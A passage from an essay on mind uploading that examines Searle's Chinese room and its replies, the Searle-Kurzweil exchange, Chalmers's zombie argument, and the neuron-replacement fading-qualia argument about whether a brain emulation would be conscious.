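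Even if the robot reply succeeds completely, it might not account for experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad believes symbols get their meaning through a system's senses and movements, so he agrees with much of the reply. But he thinks a robot with all the right connections to the world could still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding something.

### A brain made of water pipes

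The reply closest to uploading came from Berkeley and MIT. Suppose the program simulates the neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions, rather than using stored facts about restaurants. The machine and the speaker are then doing the same thing at the level of the synapses, so it seems we must either grant that the machine understands or deny that the speaker does.

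Searle first says that this is an odd reply for supporters of AI to make, because the attraction of strong AI was that we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. That objection may apply to Schank's supporters, but it doesn't apply to people who want to upload themselves, because they always intended to copy the brain.

His main answer is another story, in which the man operates a huge set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after he has made all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone tempted to say that they understand it together, he replies that the man could do without the pipes and imagine all the firings in his head. According to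 Searle, the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain" because it copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. Here the man is only turning taps, so his ignorance doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example now relies on our feeling that plumbing is not the kind of thing that understands. The German philosopher Leibniz relied on the same feeling three centuries ago when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until he could walk around inside it, as one walks into a mill. He said he would find only parts pushing one another. But someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would find squirts of neurotransmitter and nothing that explained experience, even though brains do produce it.

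Scale may also affect what seems obvious. Kurzweil puts the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion, and a man who turned one tap a second would take more than three million years to turn that many. Most readers probably picture a few dozen pipes. In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet about, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The theory is correct, but nobody can wave a magnet fast enough to produce visible light. The comparison is a good reason to distrust intuitions about unfamiliar systems, but it is not evidence that the pipes understand. Physicists had plenty of independent evidence about light, and nothing comparable links patterns of firing with understanding.

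The pipes are also a flawed model of a brain. When a neuron fires, it helps to make the next one fire. In Searle's system, water in one pipe does nothing to open the next valve. The man opens it after consulting his book, so the pipes have the brain's layout, but the man and the book control the flow. In a later exchange with Searle, Fodor took a related view. He claimed that in a genuine implementation of a program each symbol must directly cause its effect, with nobody in between, so Searle's setup does not run the program that the brain runs. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms and complained that Fodor had given no argument for it.

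Searle has a point, because functionalists usually say that it does not matter what carries out a causal role, and they would need a reason to make an exception for a man. But they can avoid the dispute by redesigning the pipes so that the pressure in each one opens and closes the valves on the next ones. The pipes would then come much closer to being a functional isomorph of the brain, and they would work without a man inside who could tell us that he did not understand Chinese.

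### The whole robot

Searle also considers these cases combined in one robot. It has a brain-shaped computer in its skull, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, and its behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. An upload in a robot body would fit this description almost exactly.

Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think that this robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks the copied synapses would play no part in our reaction, since we would feel the same about any robot that looked and acted enough like a person. If we then found out that this robot's behaviour came from a man following rules about symbols he did not understand, we would stop believing it had a mind and regard it as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle thinks learning that it ran on a program should have the same effect. He contrasts the robot with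 a dog. We cannot make sense of a dog's behaviour without supposing it has mental states, and we can see that it has eyes, a nose and skin like ours.

The discovery would weaken one reason for believing that the robot has a mind, because we would no longer need a mind to explain its behavior. But neuroscientists may one day explain everything a person does by describing which neurons fired, and nobody would conclude that their friends had no minds. Searle would answer that neurons produce minds and programs do not, but the example was meant to help establish that difference.

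People might not react as Searle expects. On his account, someone who learned that their spouse of many years had a silicon brain should stop thinking that the spouse understood them. By contrast, a widow living with an upload of her husband would have known from the beginning that it was a program derived from his brain.

### The man who memorised everything

The most common reply to the Chinese room is that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

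Searle replies by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The man still does not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system does not understand Chinese either, because the whole system is now inside the man.

He also considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

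Critics think this answer fails because a part of someone can do things that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of a person catching a cricket ball while modules in their brain solve equations they may never have heard of. So something inside the man could understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem may be true only of how it seems to the man.

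Block and the philosopher David Cole have argued that memorising the program would produce something like multiple personality, with two people in one head. Cole notes that Schank's programs answered only a few questions about events in a restaurant, but a program that could pass for a person would have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would not be about Searle's height or breakfast. If the program could also answer in Korean, those answers might express a third set of memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle.

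The philosopher John Haugeland makes the same point. He says Searle asked what it would be like to carry out the operations that are supposed to produce another mind, but nobody had claimed that doing so would give Searle that mind's understanding.

This matters for uploading because the man does the job of a computer's processor, and people who hope to survive uploading don't expect to become the processor. Suppose the man memorises Anna's emulation and works through the calculations for the moment when she burns her tongue on the coffee. He feels no pain and does not know that the numbers have anything to do with coffee. We should expect this whether Anna is in pain or the emulation has no experience at all.

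Searle reasonably objects that the only grounds for believing in a second mind are that the system gives the right answers and has a program for producing them, and he had just denied that those are sufficient. His critics have shown that he has not ruled out a second mind, but not that there is one. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany someone's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness.

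Searle is less convincing when he says that, by this reasoning, his stomach would also have a mind because we can describe it as processing information. Functionalists do not think that every kind of information processing produces a mind, and nobody has found a way to describe what the stomach does as answering questions.

Searle gives the same kind of answer to the Churchlands, who had proposed spreading the work among many agents, the way a brain spreads it among neurons. He imagines a gymnasium full of English speakers who each follow a few of the rules, and says that neither the individuals nor the group understands Chinese. The Churchlands point out that no neuron in their brains understands English, although their whole brains do.

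### What Searle allows

Searle held that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines, though people sometimes take him to have said the opposite. He also thought it obvious that an artificial machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with axons and dendrites (the fibres that carry signals out of a neuron and into it). He allowed that a different chemistry might also work, so Martians could have minds even if their brains were made of other stuff. Scientists would have to find out whether they did, just as they would have to find out whether anything besides chlorophyll can support photosynthesis.

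Searle denied that anything could have a mind solely because it ran the right program. He argued that brains cause minds, so any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and he held that a program does not supply them. In *AI and Consciousness*, a manuscript dated March 2026, Schwitzgebel points out that Searle and Penrose both explicitly limited their doubts to standard twentieth-century computer architectures. He adds that no well-known argument tries to show that every possible AI must lack consciousness.

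A robot with artificial neurons might therefore escape Searle's argument, depending on what those neurons are. If engineers manufactured cells that moved charged atoms across membranes and released neurotransmitters, Searle would have little reason to object. If the robot carried an ordinary computer running an emulation, he would say the program gave the robot no mind, whatever the computer's shape.

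A robot with an electronic circuit in place of each neuron is harder to classify. The circuits affect one another directly, so the robot is not just following a list of instructions, but it has none of the brain's chemistry. Searle would ask whether the circuits could cause consciousness as neurons do. The Chinese room argument does not settle this, because the argument is about what a program can do, and the circuits are physical devices.

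A story about a patient called Otto, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how blurred the line can be. One of Otto's neurons fails, and surgeons install a tiny artificial one that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. When the neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light comes on in the room. Searle consults his program and works some switches, and the device releases neurotransmitter just as the old cell did. Otto would surely still understand whatever he understood before, although a small part of his thinking now goes through a man following rules. (What happens as surgeons replace more of his neurons belongs to a later section.)

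The phrase "causal powers" is also of little use to engineers. Searle himself regarded it as trivial that anything that can produce a mind must have powers equal to the brain's for doing so. Similarly, any substitute for aspirin must be able to relieve pain, but knowing this does not help a chemist who does not know how aspirin works. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the powers appear to lie in the pattern of connections that does the brain's information processing. If so, a good enough emulation might have them. Searle compared the mind to lactation and photosynthesis, which suggests that he expected biochemistry to matter, but in 1980 he named no particular process. Block's suggestion about electrochemical signalling is at least specific enough to investigate.

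### Simulated storms and real sprinklers

Searle thought the idea of creating a mind by programming rested on confusing simulation with duplication. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. He asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Chalmers replies that the comparison holds only for properties that depend on more than organisation, since a simulated computer is a computer. A simulated adding machine likewise seems to be an adding machine, since you can use one on a laptop to add up a restaurant bill. The storm therefore illustrates Searle's conclusion only if consciousness is more like wetness than like adding, and he needs a separate reason to think that it is.

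Searle developed his best reason in the 1990s. He distinguished features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains and molecules, from features that depend on observers, such as money and marriage. A piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. Searle put computation in the second group. Voltages rise and fall inside a calculator, but they amount to adding 2 and 2 only because we interpret them that way. If he is right, simulated adding counts as adding because a machine's adding is only our interpretation. Pain, however, hurts whether or not anyone interprets it.

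This is a better argument than the rainstorm, but it does not refute Chalmers's view. He defines a functional isomorph by which parts affect which others, and that need not depend on an observer. If a change in one circuit makes another switch, it does so whether or not anyone is observing. Several critics, including Chalmers, have objected on similar grounds that a computer running a program is an enormously complex electronic system with causes and effects, and is more than "syntax alone". They may be right that an emulation has a real causal organisation, but they still need an argument that such an organisation is enough for experience.

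A robot body complicates the comparison with storms. A simulated rainstorm connected to sprinklers would soak people, but only because the sprinklers release real water. Similarly, when an emulated brain sends signals to a robot's motors, the motors turn simulated movement into real movement, such as lifting a cup. Nobody knows whether simulated pain also needs extra equipment to become real pain, or what that equipment would be.

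### "I Married a Computer"

Searle used these arguments against uploading in his review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He was willing to assume that all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power would come true, but he thought they had no bearing on consciousness.

Searle began with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov and could examine 200 million positions a second. He imagined a man who does not know how to play chess, sitting in a room and using a rule book to pass out symbols that happen to represent winning moves. The man does not understand chess, so Searle saw no reason to think that Deep Blue did.

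Searle wrote that anyone seriously thinking of having themselves downloaded ought to wonder whether the hardware would be conscious. He called Kurzweil's treatment of this question "plaintive", because it amounted to predicting that machines would claim to be conscious and people would believe them. Searle could already program his own computer to print "I am conscious". He compared a computer model of the brain to a perfect computer model of the stomach, which nobody would expect to digest a pizza.

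Kurzweil had tried to answer this sort of objection with the example of cochlear implants, which do part of the nervous system's job rather than just simulating it. If surgeons can replace one part, he reasoned, they might eventually replace them all. Searle replied that Kurzweil was abandoning his own main thesis, that "We will be software, not hardware". The criticism seems fair, because an implant helps a deaf person by delivering electrical signals to a nerve, and the same program running on a computer in the next room would not help them.

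In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May, Kurzweil called the review a "distorted caricature". He said that the man in the Chinese room was only the central processing unit and that the understanding was spread across the program and the billions of notes he would have to make. He also thought Searle had contradicted himself, because a machine that did not understand Chinese could not answer a competent questioner convincingly for long.

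On the stomach, Kurzweil said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation", not a simulation or the original thing. A properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He accused Searle of believing that "you can't be conscious if you don't squirt neurotransmitters" or go through some other specific biological process.

Searle pointed out in his reply that the review had expressly allowed for an artificial brain with a different chemistry. He also thought that "functionally equivalent" blurred the distinction at issue, since it could mean that a machine behaves as if it were conscious or that it produces conscious states. His pocket calculator could do sums as well as he could, or better, but it did not have the thoughts he had while working them out. As for the billions of notes, he had never supposed that a man could carry out the whole program, and he held that no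 number of steps would add up to meaning.

Searle and Kurzweil disagreed less about the artificial stomach than they seemed to. An artificial stomach that breaks down pizza duplicates a real stomach's causal power to digest, and Searle had already said that he had no objection in principle to an artificial brain that duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness. Kurzweil described his own goal as re-creating the brain's causal powers. But if that takes special hardware, uploading loses some of its appeal. Kurzweil had written that people would become immortal by making frequent backups of themselves. The backups could still bring someone back, but only on the right kind of machine, and a copy running on any other computer would be what Searle called a simulation.

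The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, saw the dispute as a clash between intuitions from traditional Western philosophy and the findings of the new sciences of mind. That is a little unfair, since Searle was appealing to neurobiology. He admitted that he could not prove a computer was not conscious, any more than he could prove it of his chair, but said computer consciousness was "out of the question, for purely neurobiological reasons". Yet later in the same review, he wrote that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness. If so, it is hard to see how neurobiology could justify such certainty about computers. Schwitzgebel is more cautious, arguing that conscious AI may prove impossible in the near future but that this is not obvious, because several leading scientific theories of consciousness would allow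 it.

Searle advised anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine to find out how the brain produces consciousness and then build something with an equally effective mechanism, roughly as engineers did with the artificial heart. People who hope to emulate brains would like to skip the first step. They hope that copying every neuron and synapse will capture whatever produces experience, without their having to identify it. But if Block's suggestion about electrochemical signalling is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer would lack what produces experience.

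## Chalmers' zombie twin

An emulation without experience would be only a functional zombie, because a philosophical zombie has a living human brain. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) describes a philosophical zombie that is his own twin.

Chalmers is looking at some trees through a window and eating a chocolate bar, and he has a dull ache in his right shoulder. His twin, who matches him molecule for molecule, is doing the same in identical surroundings. The twin's brain tells green from brown, and if someone asks about his shoulder, he says it aches. He can turn his attention from the trees to the chocolate and report on his own mental states, so he has access consciousness. But he has no experience of the green, the taste or the ache. He differs in this from the duplicate in Chalmers's argument about identity, who shared all of Chalmers's experiences.

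Zombies in films are different from Chalmers' zombie twin. They shuffle about and can barely think, but Block has pointed out that they may well experience the taste of their victims.

The idea is older than Chalmers's book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, in 1970 the philosopher Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours but who felt no pain and saw no colours. The British philosopher Robert Kirk introduced the word "zombie" for such a being in 1974, in two papers, one of them called "Zombies versus Materialists". Both argued against physicalism, also called materialism, which is the view that the physical facts determine all the facts, including those about experience. Kirk later changed his mind and now thinks the idea of zombies makes no sense.

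### From conceivable to possible

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, sets out the argument of his 1996 book more formally. Let P stand for all the microphysical truths about the universe, such as where each particle is and what charge it has. Let Q stand for a truth about experience, such as the truth that somebody is conscious. The argument is:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
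2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Physicalism is therefore false.

A situation is conceivable in this sense if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone, however long and carefully they thought. A vague mental picture is not enough. For example, Fermat's last theorem is true, so someone who pictures famous mathematicians announcing a counterexample is picturing a world in which the mathematicians have made a mistake, not one in which the theorem is false.

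Chalmers defends premise 1 by comparing zombies to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody has built one, but the description seems to make sense, and anyone who calls it contradictory should say where the contradiction is. He finds the zombie equally coherent, though he admits that this comes down to "a brute intuition".

Chalmers supports the intuition with Block's robot run by the people of China. Many people doubt that such a system would have experiences, and even those who think it would can understand the doubt. So it is conceivable that something with a person's functional organisation has no experience. Chalmers then imagines replacing the citizens with neurons, and sees nothing in the idea of a neuron that would make the absence of experience any less conceivable.

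Another of his arguments for premise 1 uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but does not know what it is like to see red. If the physical facts logically implied the facts about experience, she could work out what seeing red is like. Some physicalists reply that when Mary first sees red, she gains an ability, such as recognising red things, but learns no new fact. Chalmers thinks she plainly discovers something about the world.

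Premise 2 goes from what we can conceive to what is possible, and most of the dispute is about this step. Premise 3 is less controversial. The American philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated it by imagining God creating the world. If physicalism is true, God had nothing left to do once he had created all the physical facts, because experience came with them. If he could have stopped there and left a world of zombies, he had to do something more to give us experiences, so the physical facts are not all the facts.

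The argument requires only one difference in experience between a person and a physical duplicate, not a whole world of zombies. The duplicate might lack a toothache that the original has, or see blue where the original sees red.

### What the laws of nature allow

A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible because it can be described without contradiction, even though the laws of physics rule it out. A married bachelor is a contradiction, so it is impossible both logically and physically.

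Chalmers puts zombies in the same class as the spaceship. He thinks they are logically possible but that any physical replica of him in the actual world would very probably be conscious. In his view, brains are connected with experience by laws that physics does not include, which he compares to the laws of electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electrical phenomena mechanically, failed, and eventually had to accept charge as a basic feature of the world with its own laws. Chalmers proposes treating experience the same way and calls the resulting view naturalistic dualism. It does not involve a soul that moves the body, since he accepts that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

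Whether an upload would be conscious then depends on what the laws connect experience to. They might connect it to living neurons, in which case an emulation on a computer would feel nothing. Chalmers believes they connect it to causal organisation, so a functional copy of a person would be conscious in our world. He suspects that even the people of China would produce a conscious mind if they were organised to work like a brain. He bases this view mainly on a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time.

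Chalmers can hold without contradiction that zombies are possible and that an emulation of a brain would be conscious. Gravity could have been twice as strong, but nobody therefore expects a dropped cup to fall faster than usual. Likewise, the possibility of a world where brains produce no experience is no reason to expect unconscious brains or emulations in ours.

If the zombie argument works, a complete physical description of a brain or a computer would not logically guarantee that the brain or computer had experiences. The argument applies equally to both, so it doesn't show that a machine could only imitate consciousness, although people sometimes take it that way.

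### Philosophical and functional zombies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate of a person might lack experience, so a functional zombie would not threaten physicalism.

Block is a physicalist of this kind. Suppose pain is a particular electrochemical process in the brain. A molecule-for-molecule copy of someone in pain has the same process, so it must be in pain too, and a philosophical zombie is impossible. An emulation on an ordinary computer would only calculate that process, so it might feel nothing.

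Someone's answer about one sort of zombie does not determine their answer about the other, and philosophers have defended all four combinations.

| | An emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious | It would not be, or might not be |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical zombies are possible | Chalmers | Searle |
| Philosophical zombies are impossible | Functionalists such as Daniel Dennett | Block |

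Searle belongs where he is in the table because Chalmers reports that he allowed a zombie replica to be logically possible, and because he denied that running a program is enough for a mind. His place may still seem odd, since he rejected dualism. He thought he could avoid it by comparing consciousness with liquidity: H<sub>2</sub>O molecules cause water to be liquid, and nobody is a dualist about that. Chalmers replies that molecules arranged and moving exactly like those in liquid water could not fail to be liquid. If a brain arranged and working exactly like yours could fail to be conscious, the two cases are different, and Searle was closer to dualism than he thought. This seems right, but it would not change Searle's opinion of uploading. He could have accepted being called a dualist and still held that brains, unlike programs, cause experience.

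Refuting the zombie argument would therefore not by itself make uploading safer. If someone proved that zombies are contradictory, everyone in the top row would have to move down. They could still disagree about whether the emulation is conscious, because Block's position and Dennett's would both remain open. The proof would make uploading safer only if it also showed that experience consists in functional organisation.

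### Is the idea coherent?

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who died in 2024, claimed that people who say they can conceive of a zombie have not tried hard enough. They picture someone who behaves normally with nothing going on inside, but by definition a great deal goes on inside a zombie. It notices that its shoulder aches more than it did yesterday, worries about the cause, finds it hard to concentrate and remembers all this the next day. Dennett held that consciousness is "a huge complex of many different informational capacities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so anyone who imagined a being with all of these capacities would have imagined a conscious being.

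Chalmers agrees that we should imagine all of the twin's functions. He says that however sophisticated he makes its perception, attention and memory, whether it feels anything still seems to be a further question. He does not think it matters that nobody can picture billions of neurons, because the extra detail would only explain how the twin performs more functions of the same kind.

Dennett and Chalmers can do little to persuade each other. Dennett's objection works if consciousness consists of these capacities, but the zombie was meant to make us doubt that. Chalmers relies on zombies seeming coherent to him after reflection, but people can overlook a contradiction. His comparison with a mile-high unicycle is rather generous to his argument, because we know exactly what it takes to be a unicycle and to be a mile high. We understand much less about what it takes to be conscious, so a hidden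 contradiction would be harder to find.

Robert Kirk introduced the idea of philosophical zombies and later tried to refute it. Sepetyi (2021) disputes that attempt in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*. Kirk starts from a zombie world, which runs without experience. Adding experience would turn it into a world like ours, but its physical events already have physical causes, so the experiences would have no physical effects. They would be like the shadow of a moving car, which the car produces but which does not help to drive it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

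Kirk then considers what people do with their experiences, using the example of a woman who notices that her coffee tastes more bitter than yesterday's. She has to attend to the taste, remember the earlier one and compare them, and these are all causal processes. According to epiphenomenalism, the tastes cannot cause anything, so her brain must carry out these processes without their help, and it would do exactly the same if the tastes were absent. Kirk concludes that nothing in the epiphenomenalist account puts her in touch with the tastes. Since everyone agrees that we are in touch with our experiences, he thinks the zombie story contradicts itself.

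Chalmers answers that we can know our experiences without a causal link to them, because merely having an experience gives us a direct relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. This blocks the contradiction, but it does not explain how acquaintance lets the woman compare two tastes a day apart when her brain does all the comparing. Others who believe in zombies give up the assumption that every physical event has a physical cause, so that experiences can affect behaviour in our world. Kirk objects in his encyclopedia entry on zombies that this conflicts with empirical evidence.

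### Conceivable but impossible

A more popular reply accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2. It is based on Kripke's work on discoveries such as the chemical composition of water. Nobody could have found out by reasoning alone that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, so in one sense it is conceivable that water is something else. But given that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, a liquid made of anything else would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same. It is therefore conceivable but impossible that water is not H<sub>2</sub>O. Many physicalists think that pain is a brain process in the same way that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. We can conceive of the process without the pain, but only because thinking about the two does not reveal that they are the same thing.

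Chalmers accepts what Kripke said about water but thinks the case supports premise 2. Someone who tries to conceive of water that is not H<sub>2</sub>O may picture lakes full of a different liquid, which Chalmers calls XYZ. There could have been such a world, and the only mistake is to call the liquid water. Similarly, if we conceive of a world that is physically like ours but lacks something we have, there could have been such a world, whatever we call the missing thing. He also doesn't think we could be using the wrong word for experience, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can seem to be water without being water.

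Chalmers admits that the argument has a loophole in P, the complete physical description of the world. Physics describes how mass and charge affect things but arguably not what they are in themselves. Perhaps their inner nature is a simple form of experience, or something that adds up to experience in a brain. In that case, when we think we are imagining a complete physical duplicate of our world, we might be leaving out the inner natures that make us conscious. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and Chalmers thinks it has a lot in common with dualism. It would not obviously count against uploads being conscious, because computers consist of the same kinds of particles as brains.

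Other physicalists say the apparent gap comes from the way we think. The philosopher Brian Loar argued that we recognise pain by having it but think about brain processes through a theory, so the two ideas seem unconnected even if they are ideas of the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers responds with a dilemma about whatever feature of our psychology is supposed to explain why we seem to know about something beyond the physical. If we can conceive of our physical duplicates without that feature, physicalists have to explain the feature too. If we cannot, then zombies also have it, and it can't explain how our knowledge differs from theirs. A physicalist can reply that there is no difference to explain, because zombies are impossible.

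The philosopher Keith Frankish turned premise 2 against Chalmers with the "anti-zombie", a physical duplicate of a person that is conscious purely because of its physical make-up. This seems conceivable too. If everything conceivable were possible, zombies and anti-zombies would both be possible. But they have the same physical make-up, so if that is enough to make one of them conscious, the other must be conscious too. At least one of them is therefore impossible. Chalmers's best reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable, because although it is easy to conceive of a conscious physical duplicate, it is hard to conceive that its physics alone makes it conscious. That may be true, but he then has to reject an apparent possibility that many people find as natural as his zombie.

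About 1,600 professional philosophers answered a question about zombies in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The answer options, listed in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, match the positions in this debate.

| Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% |
| Other | 22.5% |

So about 61% thought zombies were conceivable, but only two in five of that group thought zombies were possible. The 2009 survey results were almost the same.

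We can infer little from these figures about what philosophers think of uploads, because both Block and Dennett would reject philosophical zombies. On a separate question about which groups include some conscious members, 39.2% said yes or leaned towards yes for future AI systems, 26.8% said no or leaned towards no, and many took neither side. That question did not mention brain emulations either, and a philosopher might well think an emulation is more likely to be conscious than other kinds of AI.

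### What an upload's word is worth

Chalmers's zombie twin says he is conscious. He complains about his shoulder, argues with physicalists and has written a book called *The Conscious Mind*, in which he describes his own zombie twin. In a response to his critics, Chalmers remarks that "Zombie Dennett" is right in the zombie world.

The twin also says he is conscious, which is awkward for Chalmers. The same chain of physical causes produces the twin's words and his own, so his experiences seem to play no part in explaining why he says he has them. Someone might then ask how Chalmers knows that he is not the zombie. He answers that his evidence is the experience itself, which the twin lacks, so only he is justified in claiming to be conscious. He also rejects the idea that we know about our experiences because a reliable brain mechanism detects them. Such a mechanism could go wrong without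 our noticing, and he thinks we are more certain of being conscious than any mechanism could make us.

Even if this answer works for Chalmers, it doesn't help anyone listening to him. The physical facts alone would tell us that human beings talk a lot about their inner lives, but Chalmers calls such evidence "quite inconclusive". Each of us accepts that experience exists because we have it, and we then assume that other people are like us.

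When your neighbour says she has a headache, you can safely assume she feels one, because her brain is like yours and even Chalmers doesn't expect philosophical zombies to exist. An upload doesn't have a brain like yours, so you have less reason to believe it when it describes a headache in the same words.

Physicalists have a further reason for treating the two differently. If pain is a brain process, your neighbour's pain causes her to say "ouch", so her report is evidence of the pain. In an emulation, the computer's model of that process causes the "ouch". The upload's report is as good as hers if the model of a pain is also a pain, but otherwise something other than pain is causing the report.

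Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a perfect emulation would be conscious. It says that it is conscious, as the original person would have. A functional zombie would certainly have said the same, so you should still think the chance is 50%. Now suppose another machine would claim to be conscious 90% of the time if it was and 30% of the time if it was not. If you started at 50%, its claim should raise your estimate to 75%. The more faithfully engineers copy someone who talks about their feelings, the weaker the copy's talk about feelings is as evidence that it has them.

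Conversation with an upload is still useful, because it can show whether the copying worked. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that the scan captured everything it needed to, and a 50% chance that the upload would be conscious if so. Ignoring the possibility that a botched copy might be conscious, the chance that this upload is conscious is 20%. If it talks for a year exactly as your friend would have, you can become almost certain that the scan worked, and your estimate should rise towards 50%. Further conversation can't raise it above that, which would take an argument about which systems have experiences.

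If the upload complained instead that colours had vanished or that it felt nothing, that would be a reason to stop and check the equipment. The original person would not have complained of this, so something must have gone wrong with the copy. But the complaint would not show that the upload had no experience, because the fault might have damaged its ability to describe experiences it was still having.

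Suppose Anna tells a friend before her upload that she will say "marmalade" if she wakes up in the machine and can feel things, and will otherwise keep quiet. The emulation remembers the arrangement. It checks whether it can feel things by the same process Anna's brain would have used and gets the same result, so it says "marmalade" whether or not it is conscious. If it is conscious, then on Chalmers's account it knows that it has told the truth, but it can't share that knowledge with the friend.

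## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

An upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so the case for its consciousness can't rest on its word. Chalmers (1995) makes that case in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips until no neurons remain. The question is whether the person would still have any experiences. The earlier story about Dave, who lost 1% of his brain a month, assumed that he would and was about whether he was still Dave.

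Chalmers starts by supposing that his opponents are right, and that a robot with exactly his functional organisation feels nothing because it is made of silicon. He then imagines a row of systems between himself and the robot, each with slightly more silicon than the one before. If every account of what happens to consciousness along the row is hard to believe, so is the supposition he started with.

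In the first of these systems, surgeons have replaced one neuron with a chip. The chip detects the electrical signals and chemicals that reach it, calculates what the neuron would have done, and releases the same signals and chemicals to the cells downstream. When surgeons replace a neighboring neuron as well, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so chemicals are needed only where chips meet the remaining cells. The surgeons continue until they have replaced every neuron, and if glial cells turn out to matter, they replace those too.

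Chalmers pictures himself at a basketball game, with fans shouting around him, players in bright red and yellow, a smell of junk food and a throbbing headache. Every system in the row watches the same game and makes the same remarks about it, but the robot at the far end is supposed to experience none of it. If so, the experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many. If it lasts to the end instead, the robot has it too and the supposition was false.

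### Gone at a single step

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one particular neuron would end all of the man's experience. Surgeons could then turn his experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers objects that any particular point for this change, such as when 50% or 25% of the neurons remain, would be arbitrary, and that no known law of nature contains such a jump. The surgeons could also replace the decisive neuron a few molecules at a time. Then either his experience would fade over these smaller steps, or replacing just a few molecules would end it.

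The blinking of consciousness is perhaps less absurd than it sounds. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that ordinary experience may come in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we aren't conscious during them. But this doesn't explain why one neuron should matter so much.

The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez have tried to explain it with a mathematical model, which Mogensen describes. Let *H* be the vividness of someone's experience, and let *L* depend on how many neurons are active. Vividness changes over time according to

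d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>.

As *L* falls, the level at which vividness settles falls gradually, reaching about 0.71 when *L* is −0.25. If *L* drops any lower, vividness can settle only at 0, and the experience stops. So losing one more neuron could end a fairly vivid experience.

Mogensen is unpersuaded because they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys this equation. Vividness also passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls. Chalmers had already argued, similarly, that the laws underlying any tipping point are continuous, so there are always intermediate states, and the question becomes what those states are like.

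### Joe sees faint pink

Chalmers calls the man halfway along the row Joe. Joe's experience has faded but not disappeared. Where Chalmers would see bright red, Joe sees a faint pink. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a slight twinge. Several shades of red that would look different to Chalmers look the same to Joe.

Joe tells the person beside him that the uniforms are bright red. When he is shown two similar reds, he correctly says which is darker and adds that he can see the difference, although his experience contains no difference. He isn't lying, and he makes no error of reasoning. If what people believe depends on how their brains function, Joe sincerely believes he is seeing bright red. However often he double-checked, his brain would carry out each check exactly as the original brain would have, with the same result.

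Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that Joe sees bright red. Experience does fade in everyday life, but people then function differently. Someone falling asleep responds slowly and doesn't insist that she is wide awake. A dog, whose colour experience is presumably poorer than ours, also can't tell as many colours apart. Joe's experience would fade while he functioned exactly as before. Chalmers concludes that it doesn't fade at all, and that the robot therefore sees bright red too.

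Critics have compared Chalmers's argument to the puzzle about heaps, but that puzzle depends on ignoring the vague cases between a heap and a few grains. Chalmers allows that there might be intermediate degrees of consciousness and asks what it would be like to have one.

### Searle's patient

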